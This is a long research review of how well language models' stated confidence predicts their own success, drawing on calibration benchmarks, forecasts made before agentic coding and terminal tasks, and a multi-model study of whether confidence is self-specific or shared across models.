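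| Model | ECE, sample agreement | ECE, stated confidence | Accuracy-coverage area, sample agreement | Accuracy-coverage area, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence had the lower ECE in all five models but the smaller accuracy-coverage area in three. Its Brier score, which Tian and colleagues calculated after rescaling the confidences, was worse in four of the five. Part of the difference may come from accuracy, because the most common of ten answers is more likely to be right than a single answer. Still, the trivia results support a claim about aggregate calibration, not a general advantage in finding errors.

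The size of the gain also depended on the prompt. On the science questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.219 with sample agreement and only slightly lower, at 0.201, with a single stated probability. It fell to 0.056 when the model gave four guesses with a probability for each. On the misconception questions, a single stated probability still had an ECE of 0.350.

Xiong and colleagues made a similar request to GPT-4 and four other models. The basic prompt asked for an answer and a confidence in the same reply. They used eight datasets that mostly required reasoning, such as school mathematics, counting objects and professional law, and scored the replies with ECE and AUROC. All the models were overconfident. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.180 and an average AUROC of 0.627, while GPT-3's averages were 0.520 and 0.513.

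GPT-4's results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, resemble the two-model example. Under the basic prompt, its ECE was 0.310, the worst across the eight datasets, and its AUROC was 0.810, the best. When Xiong and colleagues told it to reason step by step first, its accuracy rose to 93.6% and it stated 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE improved to 0.064, but identical confidences give an AUROC of 0.5, as with A, so its confidence could no longer help identify the remaining errors.

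| Study and experiment | What the researchers scored | When they obtained it | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, multiple choice | Probability of each answer letter | As the model answered | ECE |
| Kadavath and colleagues, judging own answers | Probability of "True" | After the answer | Brier score, AUROC |
| Kadavath and colleagues, trained predictor | Output of the predictor | Before the answer | AUROC, Brier score |
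| Tian and colleagues | Written probability or phrase | With the answer or in the next turn | ECE, rescaled Brier score, accuracy-coverage area |
| Xiong and colleagues | Written percentage | With the answer | ECE, AUROC |

The studies by Tian et al. and Xiong et al. are the closest in method, and both tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their verdicts differ mainly because Tian et al. compared stated confidence with another signal from the same model, while Xiong et al. compared it with perfect calibration and perfect discrimination. Stated confidence can outperform a poor alternative and still be too high. Calibration also varied with the kind of question. GPT-4's ECE ranged from 0.024 on trivia to 0.350 on common misconceptions in one study, and from 0.085 to 0.310 in the other, so neither study supports a single figure for GPT-4's calibration.

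### Published figures for models of 2026

Few public leaderboards report calibration alongside accuracy, but Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, includes both. Each model is prompted for a final answer and a confidence, another model compares the answer with the answer key, and the leaderboard reports RMS calibration error. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the leaderboard's figures for several 2026 models as of 1 May.

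An overconfident model's calibration error falls when its accuracy rises, even if its confidence stays the same. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have an error of about 100% minus its accuracy. The last column below gives that figure for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if it had always written "100%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |
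| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38% | 56% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error is only 3 points below the "100%" figure. Claude Opus 4.7 has nearly the same error, but it answered fewer questions correctly, and its error is 17 points below the "100%" figure. Its confidence must therefore have been lower. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS error, so Claude's average confidence was at most about 83%. By the same reasoning, Gemini's could have been as high as 97%.

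Even GPT-5.4 Pro's lower error does not show that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, because its error would also have been about 38% if it had written "82%" on every question. The leaderboard does not report AUROC, which would measure this item-level discrimination.

The newer entries give no clear trend. In August 2025, the most accurate entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50%. By December 2026, the most accurate entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39%. The next had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have a calibration error equal to its rate of wrong answers. The top entry's error was about 25 points below that level in August 2025. In December 2026, the top entry's error was about 6 points below it and the second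 entry's was about 33 points below it. Some new entries, such as Sonnet 5.5, with an accuracy of 46.1%, have no published calibration error.

The benchmark's question selection makes models look worse calibrated than they would on ordinary questions. Human reviewers considered a question with an exact answer only after several leading models had answered it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 200 wrong. A test made only of those 200 would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. Most of the models in the table are too new to have been used in the selection, but they probably make some of the same mistakes as the older models. Claude Opus 4.7's calibration error of 47% therefore doesn't mean that it overstates its chances of being right by anything like 47 points in everyday use.

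Errors in the answer key add to the problem because they cause confident right answers to be marked wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be incorrect, according to an earlier version of the benchmark's Wikipedia article. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding.

These weaknesses matter because others reuse the figure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, one of which measures miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. An overconfident model can improve on that test just by answering more questions correctly, so lower risk on the index may partly reflect greater capability.

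Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes how the model was tested, compares its answers to factual questions with those of Mythos 5 when neither had access to outside sources. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If that score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, roughly half of the additional answers were right. The comparison shows how willing the models were to answer, but it does not include a calibration error or an AUROC for any confidence they stated.

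Kale's results in the previous section include both measures for two other 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ECEs for the confidence they stated after answering are no better overall than GPT-4's in 2023, though the tests were different.

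## Asking models to predict success before they try

Most of the scores in the previous section come from confidence stated with or after an answer. A router needs that estimate before the attempt, as does an agent (a model that works through a long task by running commands) when deciding whether a task is worth starting. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such forecasts in three programming experiments, where software can check the result by running the code.

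### Single coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each involve writing a Python function. They showed the model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked only for its chance of success as a percentage. They also warned it that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The model then wrote the function in a separate call. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The researchers switched reasoning off, because a model that reasoned first could have solved the task before giving its forecast.

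Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most models still tended to predict higher chances of success on the tasks they went on to solve, so their AUROCs were above 0.5. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no less overconfident and had no better AUROCs. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve from a low starting level, but most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models did.

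### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the next experiment, the model received nine contracts for the same kind of task, one at a time. A correct function earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining earned nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined in the same reply. Earlier contracts stayed in its context, along with the results of those it had accepted. The prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

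Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each run had nine contracts, and each model worked through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so exactly half the contracts at each position were solvable.

A model that accepts everything earns $1 on half the contracts and loses $1 on the other half, so its average profit is zero. Declining everything also earns zero. A model with perfect foresight earns $1 on the solvable half and nothing on the rest, or 50 cents a contract. In general,

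expected profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

Barkan and colleagues had simulated this trade in a companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), using forecasts on BigCodeBench. When the simulated contractor used GPT-4.1's percentages without adjustment, it accepted every contract and earned nothing. With the best possible threshold, it earned about 10 cents a contract. The formula implies that it then accepted solvable contracts about 20 percentage points more often than unsolvable ones, a gap that normally corresponds to an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7.

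Under the formula, a model can also earn more without ranking tasks any better. Suppose an overconfident model accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 94% of unsolvable ones, which earns it 2 cents a contract. It then becomes more cautious and accepts only the contracts with its highest forecasts, while ranking them exactly as before. If it now accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 12.5 cents a contract.

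The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also saw their profits rise substantially between the first contract and the ninth, while their AUROCs improved only slightly. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, the rate that perfect foresight would produce, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Several smaller models became worse at ranking contracts as they gained experience. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above 50%.

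Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the models' decisions followed their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds predicted nearly all decisions, so the models made poor choices mainly because their forecasts were too high. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts a model's later decisions better than it predicts correctness. Barkan's evidence is weaker, because the model wrote the percentage just before the decision and may have kept the two consistent.

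The acceptance rates of many large models fell much further than their forecasts of success did. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. But a model would behave the same way in this experiment if it had learned from its failures that its forecasts were too high and allowed for this when deciding.

### Forecasts during longer tasks

For the last experiment, Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in existing code. They tested five OpenAI and five Claude models on 499 of its 500 tasks, with up to 70 tool calls (commands the model runs) per task. The model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers could include reasoning models because these tasks are too long to solve in a hidden chain of thought before the first command.

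All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as a model learned more about its task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The final estimate separated successes from failures significantly better than the estimate after the first tool call in only four of the ten models. The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose early in the task and then fell below where they had started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail, which gradually closed the gap between the two. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

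Confidence can also fall during a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), which also studied long agent tasks, average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. The agents succeeded on about 31% of the tasks, so they were still far too confident when they finished.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a steeper fall on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. They used one copy of the model to do the work and a separate copy to make each estimate. Before the work began, the estimating copy could read the code but not run or change it. During the work, it read a record of the steps so far.

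| Model | Actual success | Mean confidence, 25% of the way through | Mean confidence, 75% of the way through | AUROC before starting | AUROC, 25% of the way through | AUROC, 75% of the way through | AUROC after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

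Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from above its true success rate to below it, but ended up closer to that rate than before. Confidence fell about as much on successes as on failures, and it ranked successes above failures less reliably. The prompt asked the copy to look for signs of confusion, which may explain why confidence fell here but rose in the Sonnet models, though the models and tasks also differed.

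In all three models, forecasts made before any work separated successes from failures slightly better than reviews of the finished code did. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be chance. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC before starting ran from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's confidence and draws attention away from the task's difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary between tasks.

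### Terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to forecast their success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server. It used 100 tasks from TBLite and 89 from the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model saw only the task description and replied with a number between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged five replies per task and compared them with the results of up to 32 attempts. The forecasts in this table are approximate, calculated by adding the reported gap to the success rate.

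| Benchmark | Model | Mean forecast | Actual success | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 |

The forecasts tracked benchmark difficulty quite well. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark, each model's average forecast fell by more than 80% as much as its success rate. But the forecasts were a poor guide to which model was better. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks, succeeded more often on both benchmarks but had a lower average forecast on both. A router that picked the model with the higher raw average forecast would therefore choose Qwen3.5-9B, the weaker model.

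GLM-5.2, by far the largest of the three, had the best Brier score on TBLite, at 0.21. Tmax-9B scored about 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.40. Part of GLM-5.2's lead comes from its higher success rate. None of the three beat a constant forecast of its own average success rate, which would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. Models with Brier scores this poor could still have some ability to rank tasks, but Suvarna and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would measure it.

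### Rating a kind of task and predicting single items

A developer might ask a model how good it is at a whole kind of task instead of asking for individual forecasts. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested this with tables of data in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*. In a typical task, the model reads one patient's record and gives the probability that the patient has heart disease. The researchers used AUROC to score how well these probabilities separated patients with the disease from those without it. They also gave each model a description of the dataset and asked it to predict its own AUROC or rate its ability on a numerical scale.

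Across 31 datasets, GPT-4o's ratings correlated somewhat with its performance. The ratings of the three weaker models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) had essentially no correlation with theirs. The spread of the probabilities a model gave to different rows was a better predictor, explaining about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance between datasets and 27% of the variation in Llama's. A model that gives nearly the same probability to every patient probably can't tell them apart, and a developer can check the spread without knowing any outcomes.

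Self-ratings are also of limited use because performance varies so much within a subject. Ren and colleagues created 285 more tasks by asking models to predict other columns of the same tables. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's performance, and in many datasets it predicted some columns very well and did worse than chance on others. Even a perfectly accurate rating for "medical records" would therefore be a poor guide to how a model would do on a particular medical question.

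For single rows, the researchers tested whether predictions close to 0 or 1 were more likely to be right. The AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 across datasets and was higher where the model was good at the task. This result concerns token probabilities, not stated confidence, but it suggests that confidence may be least useful where it is most needed, on tasks where the model is weak.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, also worked with single questions, but instead of asking for a percentage, they had the model choose whether to solve each question itself or delegate it to a stronger model. They then had it attempt every question five times. They counted a mathematics question as one the model could solve if it got at least one attempt right, but required at least three for multiple-choice science questions, where guessing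 often works.

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of separate scores for the "solve" and "delegate" choices, where 1 is the best possible. A model scores well on a choice by making it when it should and not making it when it shouldn't. A model that never delegates gets zero for "delegate", so its macro-F1 can't exceed 0.5.

Four untrained Qwen3 models scored 0.49 to 0.53 in mathematics and 0.42 to 0.46 in science, about what a model would score by never delegating. The two smallest chose to attempt nearly all of 722 coding problems themselves, although their single attempts succeeded only 56% and 68% of the time. Two untrained OLMo2 models did better in mathematics, scoring 0.67 and 0.74. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices raised the scores of all six models to between 0.75 and 0.89 in mathematics and between 0.57 and 0.69 in science.

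Much of the improvement in mathematics came from recognising the type of question. The test combined three benchmarks, ranging from school to competition problems, so a model could score well by solving the easy set and delegating the hard one. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the questions within each benchmark. Macro-F1 fell by only 3 to 10 percentage points, and the shuffled Qwen3 choices still scored well above the untrained models. Because the score did fall, the trained models must also have learned something about individual questions.

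### Models released since mid-2026

A newer model faced a much harder test in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks working on them. The researchers excluded 13, mainly because they were already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, or 10%, compared with its average forecast of 62%.

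The forecasts still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 6 of the 26 problems to which it gave at least a 70% chance of success, and 3 of the other 61. The AUROC is imprecise because it depends on only nine successes, which give it a standard error of about 0.10. Some of those successes were also on closely linked problems that the model settled with the same argument.

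Selecting problems that the model rated above 50% probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because such a list includes many problems it overrated and leaves out any it underrated. The model may also have attempted some of the problems before making its forecasts. It solved two of the conjectures outright while preparing the list. Khaitan and colleagues excluded those two, but the model may have made partial progress on others.

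Not all recent models are overconfident, at least when they judge work they have already finished. *AgentTime* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their ProgramBench scores after completing the work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But on one task it predicted around 70% and scored 7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted around 70% and scored 14.5%.

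### Whether better-than-chance ranking is self-knowledge

One reason to read these rankings as self-knowledge is the timing of the forecasts. In Barkan and colleagues' first two experiments, the models forecast their success without reasoning and before writing any code, so they had no answer to assess. The forecasts were still informative about the outcomes, and the models' decisions followed them. Some individual forecasts also look specific to the model. On one terminal task in Suvarna and colleagues' study, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times.

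The main objection is that models could produce much the same ranking by judging which tasks are hard for models in general. On another terminal task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times out of 32 and Qwen3.5-9B never did, as one would expect if both were judging only how the task looked.

We can't tell from the contract experiment which of these readings is right, because it used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed, and left out the 676 on which the models differed. A contractor with no information about its own abilities would still have earned the full 50 cents per contract if it judged perfectly which tasks are hard for models in general.

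*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds that confidence stated during a task can separate successes from failures because it reflects how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, or how near the attempt is to its end. Comparing attempts at the same task, at the same step, isolates how well the attempt is going. This comparison doesn't work for forecasts made before the first action, because all attempts at a task look the same at that point. Those forecasts can only rank tasks, and it is unclear whether they rank them by difficulty for this model or for models in general.

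A low AUROC is not good evidence against self-knowledge either. Barkan and colleagues note in their companion post that easy and hard BigCodeBench tasks may be intrinsically difficult to tell apart, and they had no human results on the same tasks for comparison. When a model's results vary between attempts, chance also limits how well any advance forecast can score.

A more direct test is whether a model's forecasts predict its own results better than another model's. Yang and colleagues tried this with their trained Qwen3 models on the 722 coding problems, with OLMoE, a small open model, as the comparison. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate on each problem, a Qwen3 model's choice to solve or delegate still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success rate. When they instead controlled for the Qwen3 model's success rate, the correlation between its choice and OLMoE's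 success rate was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is evidence of a modest self-specific signal after training. But OLMoE's success rate is only a rough measure of how hard a problem is for models in general, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect shared difficulty. Moran and Whiting found almost no self-specific signal in models without such training, which suggests that those models' forecasts mostly rank tasks by how hard they look.

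## Testing whether confidence reflects the model or only the question

Suppose models A and B face the same 100 questions and say yes or no to whether they can answer each one.

| Questions | A gets right | B gets right | A says yes to | B says yes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 disputed | 10 | The other 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the disputed questions, each model says yes to five of the ten it gets right and five of the ten it gets wrong, so its yes is unrelated to whether it is right.

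Each model looks good when judged alone. It says yes to 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, or 90%. It says yes to 90% of the questions it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90. But on the 20 disputed questions, each model is right only half the time when it says yes. The high scores come entirely from the other 80, on which the models don't differ.

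The two models' replies often differ, so a router could use them to choose between the models, but this would not improve accuracy. Suppose exactly one model says yes on 12 of the 20 disputed questions, and that model is right on six of them. If the router chooses the model that says yes on those 12 and picks a model at random on the other eight, it gets 50 questions right on average, the same as either model alone.

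The 80 to 20 split is realistic. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of small open models and found that both were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An ordinary AUROC over all questions can therefore give little information about the cases that matter for routing, where only one model is right.

### Twenty models and six benchmarks

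Moran and Whiting designed their study to look beyond this agreement. Between February and April 2026, they tested 20 models from seven developors, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each prompt, they left out something that would have helped and asked the model whether it could manage without it.

| Benchmark | Questions | Task | What the prompt left out |
|---|---|---|---|
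| SQuAD | 1,000 | General-knowledge questions written about Wikipedia passages | The passage |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | Questions from 14 academic subjects | The ten answer options |
| LegalBench | 1,000 | Deciding whether a contract contains a certain type of clause | A formal definition |
| MATH | 500 | Competition mathematics | A worked solution |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | Olympiad mathematics | A worked solution |
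| SciCode | 421 | Writing scientific functions in Python | Background facts |

The model stated its confidence in advance by writing a brief explanation and then "true" or "false". The researchers took one reply per question and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable token at each step.

On every benchmark except LegalBench, they also asked models that had succeeded with the extra help whether they could have succeeded without it. The results below come from the question asked in advance unless stated otherwise.

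### One ranking of questions, many thresholds

Ordinary correlation is a poor way to compare yes/no answers from models that say yes at different rates. Suppose A says yes to 80 of 100 questions and B says yes to 40, all of them among A's 80. The correlation between their answers is only 0.41, even though the two models could be ranking the questions identically, with B using a stricter threshold for yes.

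Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation. It treats each yes or no as the visible result of a hidden, normally distributed score, with the model saying yes when the score is above its own threshold. The model's yes-rate fixes the threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two hidden scores for which

P(A's score is above A's threshold and B's score is above B's) = the share of questions to which both say yes.

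In the example it is 1, because B never says yes where A says no.

With 20 models, this gives a 20 × 20 table of correlations. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying patterns, or factors, that account for most of that table. Each factor would account for about 5% of the variation in the hidden scores if they were unrelated, while the first would account for all of it if every model ranked the questions identically. To allow for chance, Moran and Whiting shuffled each model's answers among the questions 100 times, keeping its yes-rate the same, and repeated the analysis.

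They ran the same analysis on whether each answer was right or wrong. This gave each question a score on the first confidence factor and another on the first performance factor, and they correlated the two. The last column below covers only questions that 10% to 90% of models got right and 10% to 90% said yes to.

| Benchmark | First confidence factor | Second confidence factor | Confidence–performance correlation, all questions | Same correlation, disputed questions |
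|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.591 | 0.230 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.376 | 0.189 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.038 | −0.028 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | 0.209 | 0.000 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | 0.431 | 0.075 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.277 | 0.149 |

A dominant first factor means that the models largely agree on which questions they can answer and differ mainly in how readily they say yes. This describes MMLU-Pro well and SQuAD fairly well, but not LegalBench, where the second factor is nearly as large as the first. Moran and Whiting argue that the second factors are partly artefacts, because a model that says yes to almost everything or almost nothing produces noisy correlations, and the noise moves variation out of the first factor. On the three non-mathematical question sets, yes-rate alone explained 63% to 95% of the differences in how closely models followed the first factor.

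The models also tended to succeed on the same questions, and the first performance factor on SQuAD accounted for about 68% of the variation. Twenty models whose confidence perfectly predicted their own performance would therefore state similar confidence, so agreement about confidence is not a fault in itself.

The correlations in the last two columns are more damaging. On SQuAD, the models' shared view of which questions they could answer explained 35% of the variation in the performance scores over all questions (0.591 squared), but only 5% on disputed questions. On LegalBench, the models partly agreed about which contract questions they could answer, but even over all questions, this shared view was almost unrelated to which ones they got right.

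Part of the fall on SQuAD comes from removing the easiest and hardest questions, which narrows the range of scores. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship stays the same. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes the same problem in research on admissions tests, where a test's correlation with later results among admitted applicants understates its value for the whole pool. If the selection halved the spread of the performance scores, that alone would reduce the correlation from 0.591 to about 0.34 under the standard formula. So the fall doesn't show that confidence works differently on disputed questions. The low correlation on those questions is still the relevant one for routing, but it is unclear how many questions it is based on, because the appendix gives 1,015 for a sample of 1,000.

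Different models could all base their confidence on how famous a question's subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models tended to rate their certainty at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. The ratings of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed fame more closely than they followed whether the model knew the fact. Within the low-certainty group, confidence was unrelated to fame but still had a correlation of 0.134 with knowing the fact. That corresponds to about 2% of the variation in confidence, and some of that may also be shared across models, since they often know the same obscure facts.

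### Whether the more confident model does better

Factor analysis describes the models as a group, so Moran and Whiting compared them two at a time to look directly for a self-specific signal. For each question, the performance difference between models A and B is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The confidence difference is 1 if only A answers yes, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. They call the relationship between the two differences pairwise calibration and measure it with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, adjusted for ties. Tau is positive when the model that answers yes tends to do better than the other.

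A covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, shows what tau responds to. Let *r* be 1 when a model is right and *y* be 1 when it says yes. Then

Cov(*r*_A − *r*_B, *y*_A − *y*_B) = [Cov(*r*_A, *y*_A) + Cov(*r*_B, *y*_B)] − [Cov(*r*_A, *y*_B) + Cov(*r*_B, *y*_A)].

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the second measures how well it predicts the other model's results. Pairwise calibration is the difference between them. In the 100-question example, all four covariances are 0.20, so each model's confidence predicts the other's results exactly as well as its own. The difference and tau are therefore both zero.

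Moran and Whiting compared the real taus with two sets of shuffled data, or null models:

- The first null shuffles four columns separately: A's results, A's confidence, B's results and B's confidence. This preserves only how often each model is right and how often it says yes. All four covariances vanish on average, and tau is about zero.
- The second null keeps each model's result and confidence together, but shuffles the questions separately for A and B. Each model remains as good at judging itself as before, while any link between the two models disappears. In the 100-question example, tau would rise from 0 to about 0.77.

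The average tau over all pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. The first two are slightly above the first null, and more pairs were statistically significant than expected by chance. In the 100-question example, a tau of 0.037 would mean that when only one model says yes to a disputed question, that model is right about 52% of the time. The percentage on a real benchmark depends on how often the models differ.

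The average tau was also well below the second null, except on MATH. Moran and Whiting call this their central result and conclude that almost all the calibration is shared between models.

Even real self-knowledge could fall short of the second null. Suppose each model's yes or no matches its own result on 90% of the questions, including the disputed ones, and the two models' errors are independent. Such confidence would be very useful to a router, but tau would be about 0.63 instead of 0.77 because the models' results differ on only 20 questions. A tau below the second null therefore doesn't prove that the models share a signal. The real values are close to zero, which is stronger evidence.

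### Models of equal accuracy

A positive tau can arise without a self-specific signal. Suppose a strong model can answer the 80 easiest of 100 questions, a weak one can answer the 40 easiest, and each says yes to exactly the questions it can answer. On the 40 questions that only the strong model can answer, only the strong model says yes, so tau is 1. To produce this result, each model needs only a shared ranking of the questions by difficulty and a rough estimate of its own overall level. A router could get the same benefit from benchmark scores.

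Moran and Whiting tested this explanation by comparing only pairs of models with similar accuracy and gradually reducing the accuracy gap they allowed. They used only questions with rates between 25% and 75% across the models. If tau came from differences in overall accuracy, it should shrink as the gap narrowed. Tau vanished on SQuAD and MMLU-Pro, and they report the same for every other benchmark except MATH, where reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could.

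This part of the study bears most directly on routing between similar models, where no benchmark score is enough to choose between them. But it has limited power to rule out a small effect, because twenty models make at most 190 pairs, many pairs share a model, and only some pairs have accuracies close enough to include.

### A model's own confidence against two rivals

The last test examines one model at a time. Moran and Whiting picked one model with middling accuracy and confidence for each benchmark, except SQuAD, for which they picked two. To get a graded score instead of a single yes or no, they asked each model about each question 20 times with randomness switched on and used the share of yes replies as its confidence.

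They compared that score with two other predictors of whether the model would be right: the average of all the models' single yes/no answers, and a simple classifier based on surface features of text, such as length, hedging words and self-corrections. One version of the classifier used only the question, and another also used the explanation the model wrote before its yes or no. All the figures are AUROCs.

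| Benchmark | Model | Its own confidence | Average of all models | Classifier: question only | Classifier: question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
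| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |

The average confidence of all models predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did in six of the seven rows, and equally well in the other. This fits the idea that confidence mostly follows how hard a question is for models in general, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual replies. The average could therefore predict better even if a model's own confidence contained information the average lacked.

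In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave nearly the same confidence to almost every question, but their average confidence still had a correlation of 0.50 with question difficulty. A better test of whether confidence reflects the model itself would take questions with the same average confidence and check whether a model is right more often on those it says yes to.

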